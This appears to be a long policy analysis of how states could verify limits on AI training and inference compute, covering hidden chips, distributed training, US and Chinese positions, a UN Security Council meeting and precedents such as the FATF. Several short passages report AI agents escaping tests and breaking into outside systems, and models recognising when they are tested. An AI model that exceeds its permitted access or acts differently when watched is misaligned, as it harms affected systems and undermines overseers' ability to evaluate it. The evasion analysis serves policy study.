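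David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if states agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to see whether a building is running than what it is computing. Better tools would let states switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

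### Chips that nobody declared

Hidden chips are the hardest problem for compute monitoring because most of the new technology works only where inspectors can install it. Shavit acknowledged that inspectors cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips. For example, if 30,000 chips could be missing from an inventory of 3 million, inspectors cannot rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The inventory therefore has to be accurate to well within 1 percent.

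The main reply is that several imperfect methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. A state that wants a hidden data centre has to obtain the chips without leaving a gap in the sales records, power them without attracting attention and keep the staff quiet. This argument is reasonable for a secret site with hundreds of thousands of chips, but much weaker for one with 5,000, which could still complete the training run in the example in about 19 months.

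### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also split one training run between data centres, so that no single site looks large enough. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on many volunteers' computers. They warn that both could make runs harder to detect and stop.

A developer could avoid a threshold on training runs by renting computing from several cloud companies and keeping each part of the run below the limit. Unless the companies share information, none of them sees the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below the reporting limit for money laundering. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, though it is unclear whether training across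 distant sites can keep up with the frontier.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) studies a difficult case, in which each site has the equivalent of at most 16 H100s and the sites communicate over home internet connections. The limit of 16 comes from the strictest proposal its author found. The 96-day run would need 1,875 such sites, or about 250 if it had two years to finish. These numbers are minimums because they assume that splitting the work loses no efficiency, and real training would lose some. A government could plausibly hide 250 small server rooms, but many people would have to know about them.

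Researchers have suggested several responses to distributed training. Baker and colleagues count all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are, so that splitting a run does not exempt it from the rule. Shavit would have inspectors sample chips from all owners together, in case several companies each contribute a few to the same run. Harack and colleagues assumed that distributed training would work with almost no loss of efficiency, and concluded that monitoring must cover small data centres as well as large ones. This makes their proposal more robust, but inspectors would have many more sites to visit. Kryś and colleagues add that export controls still matter, because a distributed run needs chips like any other.

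### Heavy computing after training

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds count the compute used for training but not for inference. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a limit of 10²⁶, and then use another 9 × 10²⁵ running it for much longer on difficult problems. The total would be well above the limit, but the developer would not have to declare anything.

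States could fix part of this by requiring a declaration for all large-scale computing, including inference and further training of an existing model. Most of the monitoring equipment would still be useful, since a network tap or a power meter records inference as well as training. Baker and colleagues designed their framework to cover both, and Shavit suggests that chips could also save snapshots during inference.

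Inference is easier to spread out than training, because separate copies of a model can answer different questions without constantly exchanging data. *Beyond Training* warns that many small deployments in different countries could together rival a large one, with each too small to notice. As a fallback, it proposes controlling the chips themselves. Total compute may also be a poor measure of the danger from inference, since a company answering millions of harmless customer questions uses a great deal of it.

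### Limits that go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows both rates applied to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, assuming that chips stay the same.

| Time from now | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | Chips for a 96-day run | Compute needed if it falls 60-fold a year | Chips for a 96-day run |
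|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | About 8 |

At the slower rate, a fixed limit would miss an equally capable model within a year, though its developer would still need a sizeable data centre. At the faster rate, inspectors would soon have to look for a few hundred chips, and later for only a handful.

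Small developers may not benefit this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training gets larger. They were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If later gains follow the same pattern, a group with 500 chips will improve more slowly than the headline rates. But the estimate relies partly on extrapolation, and it stops in 2023.

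States could lower the limit as efficiency improves, and Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring would have to widen over time. Wider monitoring would be more expensive. In Shavit's figures for 10 million chips, lowering the smallest training run that inspectors aim to detect from 1.27 × 10²⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP raises the number of checks from about 6,000 to 77,000 a year. Inspections would also cover a larger share of ordinary research. *The Closing Window* argues that the approach would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

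Baker and colleagues agree that no state can hold back a particular ability forever by limiting compute. They think verification should instead focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If governments needed more time, they could restrict the manufacture and purchase of chips, and perhaps experiments aimed at making training more efficient. Baker and colleagues call such restrictions costly. The restrictions would also require a much broader agreement than a promise to declare large training runs.

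## The positions of the United States and China

An agreement to declare or limit large training runs would achieve little without the United States and China, where companies train nearly all of the most capable models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Neither has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors check its companies or data centres.

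### What a framework would miss without them

BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI development, and model rankings support this. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked three American models highest, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best downloadable American model was about six months behind.

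These figures cover only released models. American developers have stronger ones that they use internally, and Chinese developers may too.

A G7 framework without the United States would therefore apply mainly to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and to whatever American developers do on the other members' territory. A framework that included the United States but not China would cover the top of today's ranking, but only for a while. If the members held back a dangerous ability for six months while they tested safeguards, a Chinese developer three months behind could release a model with the same ability halfway through, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

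### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to call a meeting on AI and international security. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes it easier to gain expertise that has harmful uses in cyber, biology and chemistry, which would bring AI within the Council's remit, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains. The remit matters because the Council, unlike the G7, can make decisions that bind every UN member, although the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto them.

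The four invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). None represented a Chinese company, although *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that two Chinese companies were expected to speak.

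Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the proposal that bears most directly on verification. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three areas in which Amodei wanted countries to cooperate:

1. narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
2. evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess what frontier models can do and check whether others keep their commitments;
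3. common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter for global security.

The second item distinguishes testing a model from checking whether a promise has been kept, which G7 texts often fail to do. But Amodei's proposal, as Xinhua reported it, did not specify who the inspectors would be or what they could see.

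A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, the example in the first item, is easy to agree on but very hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, already bans developing such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The AI ban would be at least as difficult to check, because a small team could ask a model for help without using much compute. It could still be worthwhile, because it would state what governments consider unacceptable and give them a reason to require safeguards at home.

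Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing would give regulators a clear way to respond to a breach, by suspending or withdrawing the licence. An international system would need governments to recognise one another's licences, or a single body to issue them.

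Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align and monitor them and keep them safe. This would be a strict rule if someone other than the developer judged the evidence. Altman also proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share vulnerabilities.

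Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to be required to share full "agent traces", records of what an agent did at each step. Of all the incident proposals, this one would give outsiders the most to check. According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days in its timeline of the July attack, and a company's one-page summary could easily leave out the most alarming ones. Traces can also contain customers' data and working attack methods, so a mandatory system would need limits on who could read them.

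The governments were much further apart than the speakers. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write rules together within the UN. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). 尚 and 谭 reported that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls. The United States also opposed new global structures, so a binding Council decision on AI safety looks very unlikely for now.

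### What the United States accepts and rejects

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that concerns about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as adding that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had already told another UN meeting that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

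The United States objects to an authority above national governments, which leaves room for smaller arrangements. It took part in the G7's AI talks and sent its treasury secretary to the Paris meeting in November, but it did not sign the Paris Call. In June it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models without consulting its allies. In each case it kept the decision for itself, which is a serious obstacle to verification because a country that accepts inspection gives up some control over what others learn about it.

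President Trump's remarks on AI risks and regulation have varied. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

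The condition about China is probably the most useful part of these remarks for anyone planning an agreement. If the administration means it, American willingness to accept limits depends partly on whether China also accepts them and whether the United States can verify that it has.

Congress may act separately. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in important ways:

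- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

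Any of these would make indirect verification easier, because other countries could examine an American regulator's work. At present they mostly have company reports and voluntary audits. But an American evaluator working inside OpenAI would report to the American government, and Canadian or Japanese regulators would learn only what that government chose to share. Because of the 18-month delay, most of the SAFE AI Act could not operate before mid-2028, even if Congress passed it immediately.

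The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and has no known AI agenda for the year. As host, it could let the French work on incident alerts lapse without voting against anything. It could also revive the plan for American-led testing standards that OpenAI's Chris Lehane described at Évian. That plan would fit the stated American position better than a new international body would.

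The United Kingdom will lead the G20 in the same year. According to ABC News, Miliband promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20's discussions and to seek a single set of global standards. The United States and China belong to the G20, so the British will have to persuade the two governments whose agreement is most needed.

### What China wants instead

China wants countries to make global rules for AI mainly through the UN. At the September meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for developing countries to have more representation and a greater say, and for governments to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards (东南网, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). Fu told the Council again on 24 November that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing technology (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

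Fu objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology, arguing that rival groups would write conflicting standards and leave countries with incompatible systems. Fu also argued that forcing countries to take sides would hurt their development, especially that of smaller countries.

The practical objection has some merit, since a test certificate recognized in only one bloc would have limited use for a company selling in both. The second objection also suits China commercially. Fu encouraged countries to support open-source AI, and Chinese companies make the best downloadable models. But that commercial interest does not make the objection wrong, and the June suspension gave American allies their own reasons to worry about depending on one supplier.

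Fu was less direct about export controls, warning in the November speech against "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers" without naming a country. The obvious target is American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions could become part of a bargain, because China would presumably want easier access to chips in return for letting others count its chips.

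According to 东南网, Fu said that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been founded in Shanghai on China's initiative, called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join. Whether it is the first depends on whether the Global Partnership on AI counts as one. More important for verification, Fu described no role for the body in testing models or inspecting states.

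Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. It updates their classification of risks and recommends technical and governance measures, according to Zhang. China also has binding interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration of algorithms for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. As issued, the measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A model that a developer uses only internally could therefore fall outside them, much as some lawyers think internal testing falls outside the EU's AI Act.

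China's emphasis on sovereignty could make inspection difficult. In November Fu opposed the use of technological advantage to violate other countries' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs, and a government could describe an unwelcome inspection in those terms. But China does not oppose inspection in principle, since it belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants. The harder problem may be that China wants international rules but has not said who would check compliance, while the United States rejects the kind of international body that might do so.

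### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Despite these differences, the two governments reached a small agreement two days after the Security Council meeting. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

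The White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence. China's State Council announced the same two things the next day but called the talks an "AI Dialogue". The White House scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each announcement, and neither passage mentions verification.

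Even as a diplomatic step, the agreement is modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. China nevertheless called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

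A channel like this could be very useful if, for example, a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computer systems. American officials might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack by the Chinese state, and a quick call from Beijing could stop them from retaliating. The danger is realistic, because American agents have already broken into outside systems by accident. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

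But the government with the escaped agent would decide whether to call and what to admit. The published passages do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A shared definition of the kind Bengio proposed would help, since Washington might count any break-in by an agent while Beijing counted only those that caused serious damage. With a definition and a deadline, each side could at least compare the other's reports with what its own companies and intelligence services had seen. If one side repeatedly failed to report incidents the other already knew about, that would be evidence of bad faith.

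### Why each side fears inspection

Moving from a phone line to inspections would be much harder, because inspectors usually learn more than what they came to check. A visit to a data centre could reveal how a company trains its models, which experiments it is running, and how soon the next model will be ready. An army or an intelligence agency might also use the same building. Even a list of sites is sensitive, since an enemy could use it to choose targets in a war.

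The two countries would worry about different secrets. American developers are a few months ahead, and a leaked training method could erase that lead. China might worry more about its chips. An accurate inventory could expose chips that buyers had obtained in breach of American export controls, along with the routes they used. An agreement might therefore have to promise that nobody would punish a state for chips it declared.

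In 2001 the United States set a discouraging precedent for AI verification by rejecting a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. Negotiators could raise both objections almost unchanged in talks about AI.

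The other fear is of being the only side to comply. An example with invented numbers shows when that fear is reasonable. Suppose two states are considering a limit on training:

- If both keep the limit, each gets a benefit of 3.
- If there is no agreement and both race, each gets 1.
- If one secretly breaks the limit and is never caught, it gets 4 and the honest state gets −2.
- If the honest state catches the cheat in time, it starts racing too, and each gets 1.

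Let *d* be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Honesty is worth 3, so cheating is worth more on average whenever *d* is below one third.

A state that intends to be honest also has to decide whether to join. If it thinks its partner will comply with probability *q*, joining is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(3*d* − 2), and staying out is worth 1. The table shows how much trust a state needs for joining to be worthwhile.

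| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value of cheating, when honesty is worth 3 | Trust needed before joining is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | Partner more than 55% likely to comply |
| 50% | 2.5 | More than 43% |
| 90% | 1.3 | More than 13% |

If cheating has a 20 percent chance of being detected, each state needs to believe that the other will probably comply before it joins, while knowing that the other would gain by cheating. Even a government that would have kept its word can then sensibly refuse to join. If the chance is 90 percent, a government can join even if it thinks its partner will most likely cheat, because it expects to find out in time.

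Better detection does not help if it exposes too many secrets. If inspections lower each state's payoff by 2.5 through lost secrets, an agreement that both sides keep is worth only 0.5, and both would rather race. The sealed facilities and monitoring devices that researchers are now testing matter so much politically because they could raise the chance of detection without exposing more secrets.

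The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose both come to believe that an open race is as bad as being cheated, with a value of −2. Joining is then better than staying out at any level of trust above zero, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one sixth. More frightened governments can therefore accept weaker verification. A president who thinks the main danger is falling behind China will demand much stronger proof than one who fears losing control of AI.

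Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Council, "The race is not a law of nature," and said the companies could slow down if they chose to. Each company could do so on its own, so this is a fair reply to executives who talk as if they had no choice. It is less persuasive as advice to a government, since one country's restraint would not stop the other from continuing. A government might still slow down first if it thought its own models were the most immediate danger.

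### The case for starting with allies

The G7 members could begin among themselves and invite China later. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed roughly this at the Évian lunch, where they called for an American-led coalition.

Allies have less to fear from one another's inspectors than rivals do. They already share intelligence, most of them have tested models together, and a mistake in an inspection would cause embarrassment, not a military crisis. They could use early inspections to learn which methods work and how often honest companies trigger false alarms. A coalition that included the United States would also cover the leading models from the start.

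Verification methods that work between allies may fail between rivals. British inspectors might accept a sealed box of American chips because they trust the people who built it, but Chinese inspectors would want to take it apart. Allies can partly address this problem by hiring teams to try to cheat during trials and by using only equipment that both sides of a later agreement could examine.

China might also treat the coalition as hostile, and Fu has already condemned groups that force countries to take sides. A coalition that kept chips from China, as Amodei reportedly wanted, would confirm that view. Supporters could answer that exclusion gives China a reason to negotiate, because membership would be valuable. But exclusion also gives China a reason to build its own chips and data centres in secret, which would make later verification harder. A coalition limited to testing standards would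 carry less of this risk than one that also controlled trade.

The United States is the weakest point in the case for verification among allies. It did not sign even the voluntary Paris Call, so it seems unlikely to let French or Canadian inspectors into American data centres soon. The other G7 members are poorly placed to insist on inspections while they depend on American models.

### The case for starting with Washington and Beijing

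The alternative is to begin with the United States and China. Two parties can negotiate faster than eight, and an agreement between these two would cover most frontier development. Unlike an agreement among allies, it would also address the objection that American rules would let China overtake the United States.

The channel agreed in September gives the United States and China a place to start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to limit their weapons. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Officials who already know each other can ask an awkward question without the other side taking it as a threat.

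The same history shows how slowly rivals can agree to inspections. The superpowers did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 24 years after the hotline. They had long relied on satellites to count missile silos, but satellites cannot show what a chip is computing. AI is also moving much faster than missile technology did, so an agreement that took even five years to reach could come after the models it was meant to limit.

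A dispute over Taiwan, tariffs or chips could also end the talks between the United States and China, and neither government's published statements about the talks mention verification. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated through worse disputes because both feared nuclear war. Supporters can cite that precedent, but it applies only if the American and Chinese governments now fear AI in a similar way, and Trump's remarks this autumn make that doubtful.

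An agreement between the United States and China would also leave the other G7 members out of the negotiations. They might have to accept limits they did not write, or learn about serious incidents only if the United States told them. The United States could reduce this problem by consulting its allies before each round of talks, as it did at times during the Cold War. But China has its own partners to consider, since it has told developing countries that they deserve a greater say.

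The two approaches could support each other if governments divided the work. Allies are better placed to try out inspections because they can tolerate and admit failures. Washington and Beijing can meanwhile agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it, which requires no access to anyone's data centres. If the allies then produced equipment that Chinese engineers could take apart and test for themselves, the two governments would have something specific to negotiate over. A coalition that kept its methods secret from China would lose most of this benefit.

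## How commitments could reach countries outside the G7

Whether verification starts among allies or between Washington and Beijing, most countries would join only after others had written the rules. Their participation still matters, because a developer can train a model anywhere with enough chips and power, and an escaped AI agent can attack a hospital in any country. The G7 has started two regimes, one on money laundering and one on missile exports, that spread well beyond their founders without a treaty.

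### How the money-laundering rules spread

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989. Its 16 original members were the G7 countries, eight other countries and the European Commission. It now has 40 members, although it suspended Russia in 2023. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies that run similar reviews among their own members.

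Pressure on a country builds in stages:

1. Experts from other countries study its laws, visit for about two weeks, and rate both the laws and how well they work.
2. A country with poor ratings usually gets a year to improve.
3. If it does too little, the FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on a public "grey list".
4. The most serious cases go on a "black list", and the FATF calls on governments to protect their financial systems from them.

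The FATF cannot fine anyone. Most of the economic cost of being listed comes from banks, which ask more questions about payments involving the country or refuse them.

In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP, though listed countries often have other economic problems that are hard to separate from the effect of the list. The FATF's own 2022 review found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many were much worse at applying them. The regime has been good at changing laws, but there is much less evidence that it has reduced money laundering.

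Countries outside the FATF had good reason to complain. Its first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 countries and territories, including the Bahamas and Dominica, and none was a member. Small states objected that rich countries were punishing them under rules they had not helped write. The FATF has listed many African countries, but South Africa is still its only African member. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that the poorest countries would face the listing process less often.

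Foreign reviewers can publicly criticise a powerful member, but they can't make it keep a reform. A 2016 peer review gave the United States the lowest rating for failing to identify the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to address this just over four years later, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States has never been on the grey list.

### How the missile rules spread

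The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and India. China applied in 2004 but the members have not admitted it.

Members apply a shared list of equipment and technology through their own export laws. They should almost always refuse to sell complete rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, but they decide case by case on less sensitive items. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who should consult it before selling the same thing to that customer. The regime has no inspectors or penalties of its own, though American law provides for sanctions on foreign companies that trade in listed items.

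Supporters credit the regime with helping to end the Condor II missile project, on which Argentina worked with Egypt and Iraq. American pressure and a shortage of money also contributed, so the regime's own effect is hard to judge. North Korea and Iran built large missile arsenals anyway. North Korea also sold missiles and technology to others, which shows how much damage a single supplier outside the regime can do.

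India long criticised the regime as discriminatory, because its members kept their own missiles and the controls also covered rockets for launching satellites. In 1992 the United States sanctioned India's space agency for buying rocket engine technology from Russia. India joined the regime in 2016. Members and non-members drew up a separate code of conduct in 2002, under which countries are meant to announce launches in advance. The code is much less demanding than the regime, and more than 140 countries have subscribed to it, about four times as many as belong to the regime.

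### Which features would work for AI

Peer review, which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses in finance, carries over best to AI. Foreign experts could examine whether a national regulator has the power, staff and records to check its AI developers, without entering a data centre. China, which joined the FATF in 2007, and the United States have both been through full reviews, so both have already accepted something similar in finance. But such a review would mainly check laws and regulators, so a country could get good ratings while a secret training run continued.

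Regional bodies would help too. Kenya and its neighbours could share a testing centre that none of them could easily staff alone.

Public listing is harder to copy because AI has no obvious equivalent of the banks. Cloud companies and chip sellers could refuse customers in listed countries, but banks are careful partly because their regulators can fine them. Governments would have to create a similar legal duty for technology companies. Listing would also mostly hurt the wrong countries, since a country that buys its AI from abroad has much more to lose than the United States does.

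A shared export list suits chips fairly well because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but it works badly for finished models because anyone can copy a downloadable model. An export list also restricts only buyers, so an AI version of the missile regime could keep chips away from a careless government while leaving every member free to train any model.

### The Hiroshima Friends Group

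Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the spirit of the G7's 2023 principles. By August 2026 it had 70 members (69 countries and the EU), according to 春夏冬. A separate community of companies and organisations that support its work had 52 members in October.

Joining is easy because members take on no binding duties. A government does not have to pass a law, open a testing laboratory or persuade any company to answer the OECD's questionnaire. A membership of seventy therefore shows that the principles are widely acceptable, but not that anyone follows them.

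The group is still useful for reaching governments that are willing to talk. In May, G7 ministers welcomed plans to bring in more developing countries, and Japan wants to use the group to spread the G7's values. 春夏冬 points out that adding members does not by itself lead to more reporting. Japan could change this by asking each member to take one small step, such as naming an official who can receive an incident warning at any hour.

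### The G20 in Miami and London's plan for 2027

The G20 is a much more promising forum in one respect, because the United States and China both belong. Its other members include India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union. The G20 has already spread AI principles from an organisation of rich countries to a wider group. In 2019 its leaders backed principles drawn from the OECD's, though these were voluntary and general.

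The next G20 summit will take place on 14 and 15 December 2026 at the Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by President Trump's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect that AI may be a major topic, but this is weak evidence about the agenda. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda. A meeting between Trump and Xi could do more for AI than a long communiqué, but the other members would not take part.

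Menéndez reports in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* that the host has also left out South Africa, a founding member. If the host can leave a member out for a year, countries can't count on having a voice when AI rules run through the G20 change.

The vocabulary is also contested. According to Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, the Trump administration has pressed its partners to call AI "super intelligence". In October, a statement by the chair of the IMF's steering committee referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" and did not mention artificial intelligence. Bello objects that if every AI system is already called "super intelligence", governments can no longer use the term for a level of ability that requires closer checks.

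Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to try to broker a worldwide AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He argued that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. After the Paris meeting in November, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain still wanted to take common AI standards to the G20.

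The institute gives Britain an advantage, since few governments know as much about testing frontier models. Britain's claim to be an honest broker is weaker. Chinese officials may not see it as neutral, because it shares intelligence with the United States and relies on American companies for the best models. Burnham has also promised Trump a measured approach and spoken of finding a middle way between AI's benefits and dangers. Those remarks should help keep the Americans involved, but they don't specify what the agreement would require.

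A realistic result for 2027 would probably be a common definition of an AI incident or a set of shared tests. Inspections seem much further off, because the G20 has no inspectors and works by consensus, so a single member could block inspections.

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research for governments. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from any one country. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Its meetings are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

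These bodies are the most inclusive route, because every UN member can take part in the dialogue. A small country could use the panel's reports to check what developers tell it, without employing its own experts. The Elders, a group of former leaders, have called for a more inclusive global dialogue on AI and see an essential role for the UN.

But the General Assembly kept the panel's mandate narrow. The mandate excludes military AI, and the panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel has no right to examine models, including unreleased ones, so it depends on what developers and other researchers publish. For example, it could report published evidence that many models now recognise when they are being tested.

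The Assembly approved the panel's membership by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States voting against. China told the Security Council in September that it supports a central role for the UN. This split makes it unlikely that either UN body will soon gain powers over American companies, though the panel can still publish.

### Technical standards

Standards bodies write detailed instructions that companies and regulators can use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, whose members are national standards organisations, including the American and Chinese ones. Each full participant has one vote, so Kenya's vote formally counts as much as America's. In practice, to have influence, a country also has to pay experts to attend years of meetings, and large technology companies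 can afford to send many more.

The standards are voluntary, but a government can require them in law or when it buys software. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. Standards from CEN-CENELEC and ETSI, the European bodies that the G7 ministers named in October, can gain legal force more directly, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of EU law.

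Unlike the other routes, this one already has a working market in outside audits. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in 2023, and certification companies check whether organisations follow it. The auditors look at procedures, such as who assesses risks and how staff report problems, but don't certify that a model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and its models still broke into outside systems during tests the following year.

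A standard for classifying incidents or reporting test results would be valuable, but standards usually take several years to write, and frontier models change several times a year.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada and the EU have gone further than most G7 members in linking their rules. In December 2025 they agreed to launch exploratory talks on accepting each other's conformity assessments for products that use AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). These assessments check that a product meets the rules before it goes on sale. The talks would use an existing protocol in their trade agreement. The two sides also planned closer work between Canada's AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Office.

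The plan could allow each side to accept tests done by the other. A laboratory in Toronto, for example, might one day certify a medical AI system for sale in Germany. But the plan covers products and not assessments of how dangerous a frontier model is, and because it is described as "exploratory", either side is free to stop.

Two days before the Montréal summit of 30 October 2026, Bello argued that Canada and the EU should jointly seek visibility into models that companies use internally and may never release. The reasoning is strong because companies use new models internally first, including for AI research, so governments that see only released products will learn about the most dangerous abilities late. Canada and the EU would also be a larger market together than either is alone, which gives developers a reason to listen.

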